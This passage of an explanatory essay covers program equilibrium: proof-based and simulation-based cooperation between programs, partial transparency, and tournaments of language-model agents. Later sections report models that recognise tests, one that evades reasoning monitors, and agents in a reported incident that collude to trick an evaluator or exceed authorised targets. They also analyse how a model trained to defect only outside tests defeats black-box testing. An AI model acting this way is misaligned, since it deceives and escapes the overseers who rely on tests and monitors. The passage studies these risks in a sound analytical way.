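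3. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then the system can prove □Ψ → P, because that is what Ψ means. It can also prove □Ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that the system can reproduce. From these two it can prove P. So □Ψ → □P.
4. The program's text already gave □P → P. Joining the two implications gives □Ψ → P.
5. But □Ψ → P is exactly what Ψ means, so the system has now proved Ψ.
6. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and □Ψ → P then gives P. DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot.

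Only the first step depends on how DupocBot works, and the rest is the proof of Löb's theorem. A single sentence that refers to itself replaces the endless chain of "proves that it proves".

A real program must find the proof within its length limit, k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that it can for every k above some threshold. The same argument works for all of these limits, and applying it to a particular k lengthens the proof by little more than the space needed to write k down. Writing a billion takes only ten digits. As k grows, it soon exceeds the length of the proof, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

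The two programs don't have to be copies. Let A be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1". If each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, then □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so

□(A and B) → (A and B),

and by Löb's theorem both statements are true. The programmers can use different languages and, within limits, different proof systems. Critch proved a version for programs with limited searches, on condition that the limits are large and allow extra room for longer opponents. The result survives some randomness too. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. With q at 0.95, two of them both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

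A DupocBot that has found its proof can't collect 5 by defecting at the last moment. This holds even in a case Critch considers, where two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same instant, so that neither answer can influence the other. A program that defected at the end would have different code, and an opponent that had read this code would find no proof of cooperation.

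That reply assumes that the program a player shows is the one that runs, and that nobody can swap it after the exchange. Tennenholtz's set-up comes close to guaranteeing this because one computer runs everyone's programs. A government that ran its program in its own data centre would offer no such guarantee. Its rival would have to trust that the code on display was the code in use, which is a narrower thing to check than a promise about future conduct, though not always an easy one.

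### Kinder-looking programs that fail

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Critch and colleagues also analysed CUPOD, or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with large proof-search limits defect against each other, even though the design seems friendlier and never defects against a cooperator.

The same theorem explains this result. Let P be "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". If P has a short proof, CupodBot finds it and defects, so □P → P, and P follows by Löb's theorem. The argument works for either cooperation or defection. Against copies of themselves, the programs take whichever action they search for a proof of, so DupocBots cooperate and CupodBots defect.

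Another design, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". It works well against simple opponents, cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against DefectBot. But it defects against its own copy, because a proof that two DIMCIDs will both defect also proves that conditional statement, and so would make them both defect. It defects against CupodBot for a similar reason. The mirror-image design cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too", and it does cooperate with itself and with DupocBot.

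When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets 0. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so a short proof that CupodBot cooperates would become an equally short proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot would find that second proof and defect, contradicting the first. DupocBot's search for a proof that CupodBot cooperates must therefore fail. CupodBot's search for a proof that DupocBot defects fails by the same reasoning, and each program falls back on its default. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture this result, because the swap works only in a proof system that treats the two words alike. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it with an argument of this type in a fully specified system and checked the proof by computer.

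Critch and colleagues apply their findings to human institutions, where two organisations may get along mainly because neither knows enough about the other to expect a betrayal. If they share more information, each may learn just enough to predict conflict and so cause it. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know that you will" before becoming transparent. Each side's inspectors could then confirm that the other follows the rule, and the two could sign a joint statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would contain no penalties, but reading it would lead both sides to cooperate.

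The idea is appealing, but officials can reinterpret or change a rule in ways that a program cannot. Barasz and colleagues thought governments and companies were more like their programs than individual people are, but they didn't consider the application straightforward either.

They also saw a flaw in FairBot that DupocBot shares. Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot and get 3, when they could defect and get 5. Some readers may find that decent rather than wasteful, but the researchers answer that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for not having mutated into something worse. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against CooperateBot.

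PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger set of axioms for the DefectBot test. To prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, it must show that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. That amounts to proving that the basic system is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem the system cannot do itself. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still listed a PrudentBot with a limited search as an open problem. They thought it worth pursuing because unconditional cooperators sustain defectors in a mixed population, and programs that drove out the unconditional cooperators might leave the defectors with nobody to exploit.

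### The cost of searching

Searching for a proof by going through strings in alphabetical order is infeasible. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^20 strings of ten characters and 10^200 strings of a hundred, and any useful proof would be longer than that.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds in whatever order DupocBot searches for proofs. If the programmers put the proof of mutual cooperation first, two DupocBots will find it in a fraction of a second. But a prepared proof works only against opponents written in the way the programmers expected, which brings back some of the brittleness of requiring exact copies. A smarter search, like those in existing proof software, would cover more opponents but take longer. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DupocBot could run this way on an ordinary computer.

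Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, since checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. A player who wanted to cooperate could therefore write the proof and hand it over with the program, leaving the opponent only to check it. The player is better placed to write the proof because they wrote the program. This approach would suit short programs designed for the purpose, but large neural networks are so hard to interpret that useful proofs about their behaviour may be infeasible.

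### Cooperating by simulation

Instead of proving what an opponent will do, a program could run the opponent's code and see. The obvious version breaks down when two such programs meet, because each runs the other, which runs the first, for ever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this with a little unconditional generosity:

*With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do whatever it does.*

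When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate without running a simulation. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, each player's program starts a chain of ten runs on average, counting its own. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

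A program that always defects gets 5 when the simulating program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.1 it earns

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4,

compared with 3 for cooperating. The generosity costs the simulating program a little, since it averages 0.9 against a constant defector, where DupocBot would get 1.

A constant defector isn't the hardest opponent to deter, however. An opponent might cooperate most of the time and defect occasionally. Say it cooperates with probability p. It does so in the simulation as well as in the real game, because it receives the same input in both and cannot tell them apart. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff works out as

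1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

This equals 3 when p = 1. If p falls from 1 by a small amount d, the opponent gains 2d, because defecting against a cooperator gives 5 instead of 3. But the simulating program's probability of cooperating also falls by (1 − ε)d, and each time it defects the opponent gets 0 instead of 3. The opponent therefore benefits only if 2 > 3(1 − ε), or ε > 1/3. The payoff curve bends downwards because its p² term is negative, so if a small reduction in p doesn't benefit the opponent, no larger one does. Full cooperation is therefore a best reply only when ε is at most 1/3.

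Comparing cooperation only with constant defection would give the wrong limit on ε, 1/2. At ε = 0.4, a constant defector earns 2.6, less than the 3 from always cooperating, but an opponent that cooperates five times out of six earns about 3.02.

The lone defector's payoff matters as well. If it were 6 instead of 5, occasional defection would gain 3 each time and lose 3(1 − ε), so no positive ε would be small enough to deter it. DupocBot doesn't have this problem, because no opponent can get the lone defector's payoff from it, however large that payoff is.

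Simulation avoids the search for proofs and works on programs that nobody can interpret. It also responds identically to programs that behave the same way, even if their code differs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that the simulating and proof-based programs cooperate with each other, so players need not agree on a method in advance. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses remaining practical questions, such as whether the chains of simulation waste too much computing time and how to stop these programs from cooperating with CooperateBot.

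### Three or more players

With more than two players, simulation may never finish. In a three-player game, a program has two opponents to simulate, and each of those simulations may start two more. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the tenth generation would average more than 350 runs. The process is sure to stop only if ε is at least 1/2, well above the 1/3 limit for deterring defection in the two-player example.

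Simulating one randomly chosen opponent limits the number of simulations but can make it impossible to know whom to punish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give an example in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the payoffs unchanged or transfer 3 from either of these players to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6.

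If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. If player 1 responds by taking 3 from it, player 2 still has 8, which is more than the 6 it gets by cooperating. Player 2 falls to 5 only if player 3 also stops cooperating, so both of the others must respond to deter it. Suppose player 1's program simulates only player 3, and player 3 defects. Player 3 might be cheating or might be punishing player 2, so player 1 can't tell which of them to penalise.

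Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have been played. If there have been none, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every player in each earlier round, passing on the list with its opening entries removed, so that each simulated program starts from an earlier point. The simulations can go no deeper than the number of rounds, so they end. The programs also see the whole history instead of only the last move, which lets them work out who defected first.

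Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, no simulation-based method can sustain everything that Tennenholtz's exact copies can, although mutual cooperation is still possible in the three-player example. Three companies could get such a list from a public source of random numbers, if they could agree on one and confirm that every program used it.

### Too many equilibria

Exact copies can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that the players could produce them by some combination of moves, with each player randomising independently if necessary. Individually rational means that every player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the safety-test game that minimum is 1, since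 a company that defects never gets less.

Game theorists call such results folk theorems because an earlier one, about repeated games, circulated among them before anyone published it. In Tennenholtz's proof, all the players submit the same program text, which specifies a move for each player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. As long as the agreed moves give every player at least its minimum, nobody gains by submitting something else. Cooper and colleagues prove nearly the same result for simulation with shared random numbers, provided each player gets more than its minimum.

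Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose the shared text has B always cooperate while A cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. A's average payoff is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, and B's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B does best to accept 1.2. Reversing the roles favours B just as heavily. If each company submits the version that favours itself, the texts don't match, both programs defect and both companies get 1.

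Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If B submits DefectBot, nothing A writes will change what B's program does, so A might as well submit DefectBot too. But this equilibrium is weak, because a company that switched from DefectBot to DupocBot would still get 1 against DefectBot. It would get 3 once its rival also switched, and it would never risk getting 0. Moving from defection to cooperation therefore looks manageable where the only attractive bargain is for both sides to cooperate fully, though Critch and colleagues leave open the conditions under which a whole population of programs would make the move.

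Disputes over how to share a gain are much harder to resolve. In the earlier example of two sides contesting a prize worth 1,000, any binding division that gave one side between 480 and 520 was better for both than fighting. Transparent programs could enforce any of those divisions, but they don't help the sides choose one. If one side publishes a demanding program first, the other may have no better option than to accept.

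Barasz and colleagues recognised this limit in 2014. They wrote that in games with several good outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining problem without indicating how to solve it. They expected larger groups to be harder still. It is much easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize that they all lose unless a majority accepts the same split.

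## Does that theory apply to AI systems that cannot be fully read?

The programs in those theorems are a few lines long, and those lines determine what each program will do. A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. A rival who obtained the weights could run the model, but could not find in them a rule like DupocBot's, which is to cooperate only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. The operator could also retrain or replace the model after the rival had inspected it. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence about which software is running, might reveal a replacement, but it would not show what the software will do.

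Training networks to read one another is also hard. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that at least one of the two networks would have to process an input network as large as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had succeeded in training general-purpose networks to do this.

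Rivals are therefore more likely to have partial transparency, in which each learns only part of how the other decides. A company might be able to query a rival's model without seeing its weights, or it might know only that both models belong to the same family. How much cooperation this can support depends on what a cheater could still hide.

### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues extend open-source games to programs that cannot be fully read. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each real opponent produces. The model reduces to an open-source game if the map always gives probability 1 to the right program, and to an ordinary game if the map produces the same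 belief for every opponent.

DupocBot needs a new rule when it has only probabilities for which program it faces. The adapted version searches for a proof that each possible opponent would cooperate with it, then adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it finds a proof. It cooperates if the total reaches a chosen caution threshold. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70 per cent to facing DupocBot, 20 per cent to CooperateBot and 10 per cent to DefectBot. The total is 90 per cent, so it cooperates if the threshold is 80 per cent and defects if it is 95 per cent.

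If the opponent is DefectBot, the less cautious program is exploited, which could never happen to the original DupocBot. The proofs are also less reassuring than before, because they concern what each candidate would do if it knew for certain whom it faced, while the real opponent acts on its own uncertain belief.

### Cheating that leaves no trace

A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always change what its program does without changing what its opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there must be a substitute program that takes that action on that belief and gives the opponent the same belief as the original.

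Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody chooses at random) are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. In the safety-test game, that leaves only mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose companies A and B have submitted programs that both keep the safety test, for a payoff of 3 each. If A swaps its program for one that looks the same to B's program but skips the test, B's program receives the same belief as before and still keeps the test. A then gets 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The same swap rules out every outcome in which either company would gain by changing its move alone. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does when the programs can read each other.

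In the prisoner's dilemma, concealment by one side is enough to prevent cooperation. If only A can deviate undetectably, A skips the test in any pure equilibrium. B would then get 0 by testing, but it can guarantee itself at least 1 by skipping, so it skips too. B therefore gains nothing by letting A read its system while A's own system stays opaque.

Having undetectable deviations is a demanding condition because it covers every program and every belief. But a cheat can break a particular deal with just one substitute program that resembles the promised one and defects when it matters. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which an extra measurement can improve a contract only if it reveals something new about what the other party did. Similarly, detailed knowledge of a rival's model doesn't help if none of it bears on how the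 model will act.

### When tests look like tests

In black-box testing, the tester sees only a model's responses. If B tests A's model on a set of inputs, A can submit a model that cooperates on all of them and defects elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter this only if the model cannot tell test inputs from those in the real interaction.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose B runs n independent trials of A's model before the safety-test game and cooperates only if the model behaves well in all of them. A has built the model to defect whenever it judges that the situation is real. It always recognises the real decision, but it mistakes each trial for the real thing with probability f. A gets 5 if the model passes every trial and 1 if it fails any, so on average A gets

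1 + 4(1 − f)ⁿ,

compared with 3 for an honest model. Cheating pays whenever (1 − f)ⁿ is greater than one half. If f is 1 per cent, 69 trials are enough to deter it. If f is 0.01 per cent, deterrence takes about 6,900, and if the model never makes the mistake, no number of trials is enough.

If the model cannot tell a trial from the real game at all, one trial is enough. The model will then defect in the trial with the same probability as in the real game. Failing the trial lowers A's payoff by at least 2, while defecting in the real game raises it by only 2, and only if the model has already passed the trial.

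Current models are good enough at spotting tests for this to matter. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when researchers were testing it, and that one of its replies to them read "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a good result harder to interpret, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. After a hacking incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning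 that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh such results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

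None of this shows that these models behave worse when they detect no test, since a model can recognise a test and still act as it otherwise would. Between rivals, however, the greater worry is what an operator might train into a model, rather than what the model learns by accident. A dishonest operator could more easily train a model to behave well only during tests if it already recognises them.

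The obvious remedy is to make the tests more like real use. OpenAI's system card has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. A company can do this with its own records, but a rival would need access to those records, which may contain secrets. There may also be no past traffic for simulating the decisions that rivals worry about most, such as whether to abandon an agreement once it becomes burdensome.

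### Eight programs in full view

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments to test how much cooperation different levels of transparency would support. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector scores 3, and the cooperator it exploits scores −1. Players choose from eight programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
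| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
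| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect |

Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they always defect and get 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which both players choose at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. They both cooperate 11 times out of 18 and get 1.5 each on average.

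DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each plays it with a probability of at least one ninth. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, so if CooperateBot made up more than two thirds of the mixture, switching to DefectBot would earn more than 2. OBot exploits TitForTatBot, so TitForTatBot is limited to two ninths when CooperateBot is at its maximum, and DupocBot must make up the remaining one ninth.

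An equilibrium may exist without anyone reaching it, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived.

That result is fairly robust but not universal. When the researchers added two hostile programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation, and nearly all the others were still in mutual defection when the simulation ended. One of the added programs cooperates with everybody except DupocBot, so it benefits DefectBot and hurts DupocBot, the program that sustains cooperation.

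The outcomes of two of the pairings also depend on an unsolved problem. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot, facing DefectBot, searches for a proof of cooperation and finds none. To predict this, DupocBot must prove, within its own length limit, that a search of the same length fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof would fit. The main results assume that it would not. If it would fit, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation instead of all of them.

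The random starts may also favor cooperative programs more than real conditions would. Each program begins with an eighth of the population on average, whereas a new cooperative program might have to spread among rivals that nearly all defect.

### What happens when the view is blurred

Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency by giving each program a belief that put more weight on programs resembling its real opponent. In one set of experiments, they measured resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs acted differently. In another, they compared the structure of the programs' source code. The level of transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. For example, identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a level of 0.5 is equivalent to one and a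 half answers.

At each level of caution, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared once transparency reached a threshold, and it remained available at every higher level.

| Caution | Threshold, behavioural signal | Threshold, source-code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation at 0.48. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above this threshold, although no population settled there. More cautious programs needed greater transparency to cooperate, and those that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

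Three narrow windows below the thresholds were exceptions, all with behavioural signals. At a caution of 0.9, for example, populations with a transparency between 0.34 and 0.37 never settled and instead cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot. Both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Slightly more transparency restored mutual defection, so more information does not always increase cooperation. The single threshold also disappears if the unsolved proof problem is resolved the other way. Cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate patches at low transparency.

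These results look much more hopeful than the theorem on undetectable deviations because of the library of programs used. No two of the eight programs produce exactly the same signal unless transparency is zero, so a player who switches to a defector always reveals some evidence of the switch. Nobody in the experiment could design a defector to imitate DupocBot's signal. A company that wanted to cheat would try to do that, so the thresholds are a guide for blurred but honest signals, not for how much transparency would be enough between determined rivals.

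### Cooperating with something similar

Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents may need even less information than a list of candidates. Each agent sees only a number measuring how different the two agents are. In their simplest example, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

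If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold by a small amount d. The gap also rises by d, so A's agent now defects with probability 2d, and B's agent defects with probability d because the gap is wider. A gains 2d from its own defections and loses 3d from B's, so the change leaves A worse off. A would benefit from the change if cooperation were worth less than 2 to the other player.

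With a suitable measure of difference, this method can support every outcome that fully readable code can, including very unequal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that in some settings the best equilibrium, if there is one, gives both players the same payoff, which full transparency does not guarantee. The result holds when the game is symmetric, each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, and the measure treats both players alike, scores copies as the most similar and reveals little about very different agents. An equal-payoff equilibrium would remove much of the bargaining over which equilibrium to choose, although a dispute between a leading AI developer and a lagging one is unlikely to be symmetric.

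They then tried the idea with neural networks, in a more complex game where the payoff was −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. In 26 of these, the networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff across the runs was −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, but quickly unlearned part of this during further competitive training. So networks can learn to cooperate on the basis of similarity, but in these experiments they needed preliminary training to do so.

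A similarity score can certify that two systems behave alike on the inputs used to compare them. In these experiments, the score was the average difference between the networks' outputs over sampled inputs, plus noise. An operator who altered a model's behaviour on one input in a million would barely change that average. If an important decision depended on that input, the operator could deviate without being detected.

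### Shared origins and open internals

Two agents might also infer similarity from a common origin. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that agents could cooperate if they could tell that similar learning procedures had produced them. It is easy to find out whether both sides use the same model family, and this gives some evidence of how each is likely to reason. It does not show what instructions each operator has given its agent, or whether one of them has retrained its copy. Rival states may not share a model family.

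Common origins can also produce unwanted cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that, in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Their paper therefore treats cooperation between AI systems mainly as a danger. They model agents that could report one another to a human overseer as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation means collusion.

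Interpretability research, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, goes further than tests or family resemblance. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help identify internal features that would let other agents predict a model's behaviour. It would also make cheating harder, because a substitute model would have to match the promised one internally as well as in its answers. For instance, inspectors could look for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and see whether the model's choices change.

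If the choices did change for the worse, the inspectors would have strong evidence of a hidden condition. If they found nothing, they would have learned less, because the condition might lie in a part of the network they had not understood. To certify that a model will cooperate, they would have to show that nothing in it leads to defection on any input it is likely to receive. Explaining most of the network would not be enough, because a small part could hold the trigger. They would also need the weights, which a company has good reason to withhold, since anyone who has them can run the model. Their findings would hold only until the operator next trained the model.

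## Do today's AI agents cooperate when given these mechanisms?

The theorems about readable programs show what players could achieve if they wrote the right programs. In 2013, users of the online forum LessWrong could enter programs of their own in a contest announced in the post *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*. Each program would receive its opponent's source code and then cooperate or defect, once. A sample entry cooperated with any opponent that would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates.

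*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 competing programs ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80 per cent of the time.

Luck played a large part. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter ran the contest another 100 times, they each averaged about 26 and the random winner slipped to third. The new leader cooperated only with those three. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that a program simulating it might run out of time and score nothing. The new runner-up never cooperated in the original contest. Its author had expected it to meet and cooperate with many programs that copied their opponent's move, but few entered.

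The result depended more on the entrants than on the merits of conditional cooperation. Cooperating conditionally earns little extra when hardly any other entrants do the same, and many entrants had little time and were working in an unfamiliar programming language. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a successor tournament, held in 2014, that used a repeated game and made simulating the opponent a safe, built-in command. Its joint winners simulated their opponents to find out which ones would punish a defection, and mostly cooperated with those.

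### Programs that language models write

Language models can now take the programmers' place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could follow a strategy written by someone else. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop the models from guessing, they deleted the comments and gave the programs uninformative names. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. It was still right 84 per cent of the time when every variable and function also had a meaningless name, so it was following the logic and not just the labels. Models were less accurate on programs that used randomness.

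One error in eight is a lot if a rival gets to choose the program, because the rival would search for code that the reader misjudges. Nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool a reader. The test also covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which can be misleading. OBot, one of the eight programs in the transparency experiments, would pass the test but defect against DupocBot. PrudentBot would fail it, although it cooperates with its own copies.

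Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote a program to play ten rounds. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one of that colour, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

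Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some (the cooperative agents) to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The deceivers and plain maximisers exploited those agents, but only moderately.

Programs inspected their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents learned from past play instead, and in the prisoner's dilemma their programs became simpler, converging on variants of tit for tat. The later stages were therefore closer to an ordinary repeated game than to a test of program equilibrium.

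When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner fed the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, the results differed between the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up with all cooperators or all deceivers, depending on its starting mixture. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The researchers suggest that reciprocity is easy to write down in the prisoner's dilemma but hard to express as rules for moving around a grid. If so, better programmers should narrow the gap. But the evidence comes from one model and ten runs of each pairing, and most disputes between companies or states are harder to reduce to simple rules than either game.

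### Strategies in plain language

Glass tested nine strategies written as short documents in ordinary English instead of code. They played a game in which a "dictator" either splits 60 units evenly or keeps them all. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Every strategy played every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

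Glass assumed that each extra unit matters less the more a player has, and valued an amount v at ln(1 + v). Half the prize is worth 3.43 and all of it 4.11, so a dictator who shares the prize equally loses 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much.

The top strategy, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it, and scored 59.1 in total. A strategy that refuses to share with defectors, or with anyone who shares with defectors, scored 59.0. Always sharing scored 48.1. Never sharing came last with 40.4, because only the strategy that always shares shared with it.

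When Mirror plays Mirror, the text is consistent with both sharing and taking. Löb's theorem settles the same puzzle for DupocBot, but here the AI judge simply picked sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategies. Two newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same games and agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively.

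Glass also simulated populations under strong selection. For about 80 per cent of starting mixtures, unconditional givers died out and three conditional strategies each ended up with a third of the population. For the rest, the givers survived because another strategy punished anyone who would exploit them. Universal selfishness was also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the first to share when everyone else is selfish.

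Two features of the design favour cooperation. Entrants give up little by sharing, and the judge applies each document faithfully, so an entrant cannot publish one strategy and follow another.

### Four mechanisms side by side

The broadest comparison is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points.

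The models played four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 3 and the other player got 0. In a public goods game, three players chose whether to contribute to a common pot. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from 2 to 5, and undercutting the other earned a bonus. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Every combination of models played every game three times under each mechanism, except in the reputation games, where partners changed constantly. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

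The mechanisms work in different ways.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, so a match lasts five rounds on average. If both cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma brings 2 × 5 = 10. Defecting at once brings 3, and then 1 in each of the four further rounds expected, for a total of 7.
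- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partner has behaved. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's past partners behaved.
- **Mediators.** A mediator is a third party to which players can hand their decision and whose rule for acting is known in advance. A good rule is to cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise to defect for those who did. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating then gets 2 against another delegator, where refusing gets at most 1. Against a player who does not delegate, it does as well as defecting.
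- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a defector must pay the other player 1.5, for example, cooperating is the better move whatever the other does, just as it was with a large enough fine in the safety-test game.

Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose its own mediator or contract. The players then voted on the proposals, and each decided whether to use the winner.

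The table gives the average welfare, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
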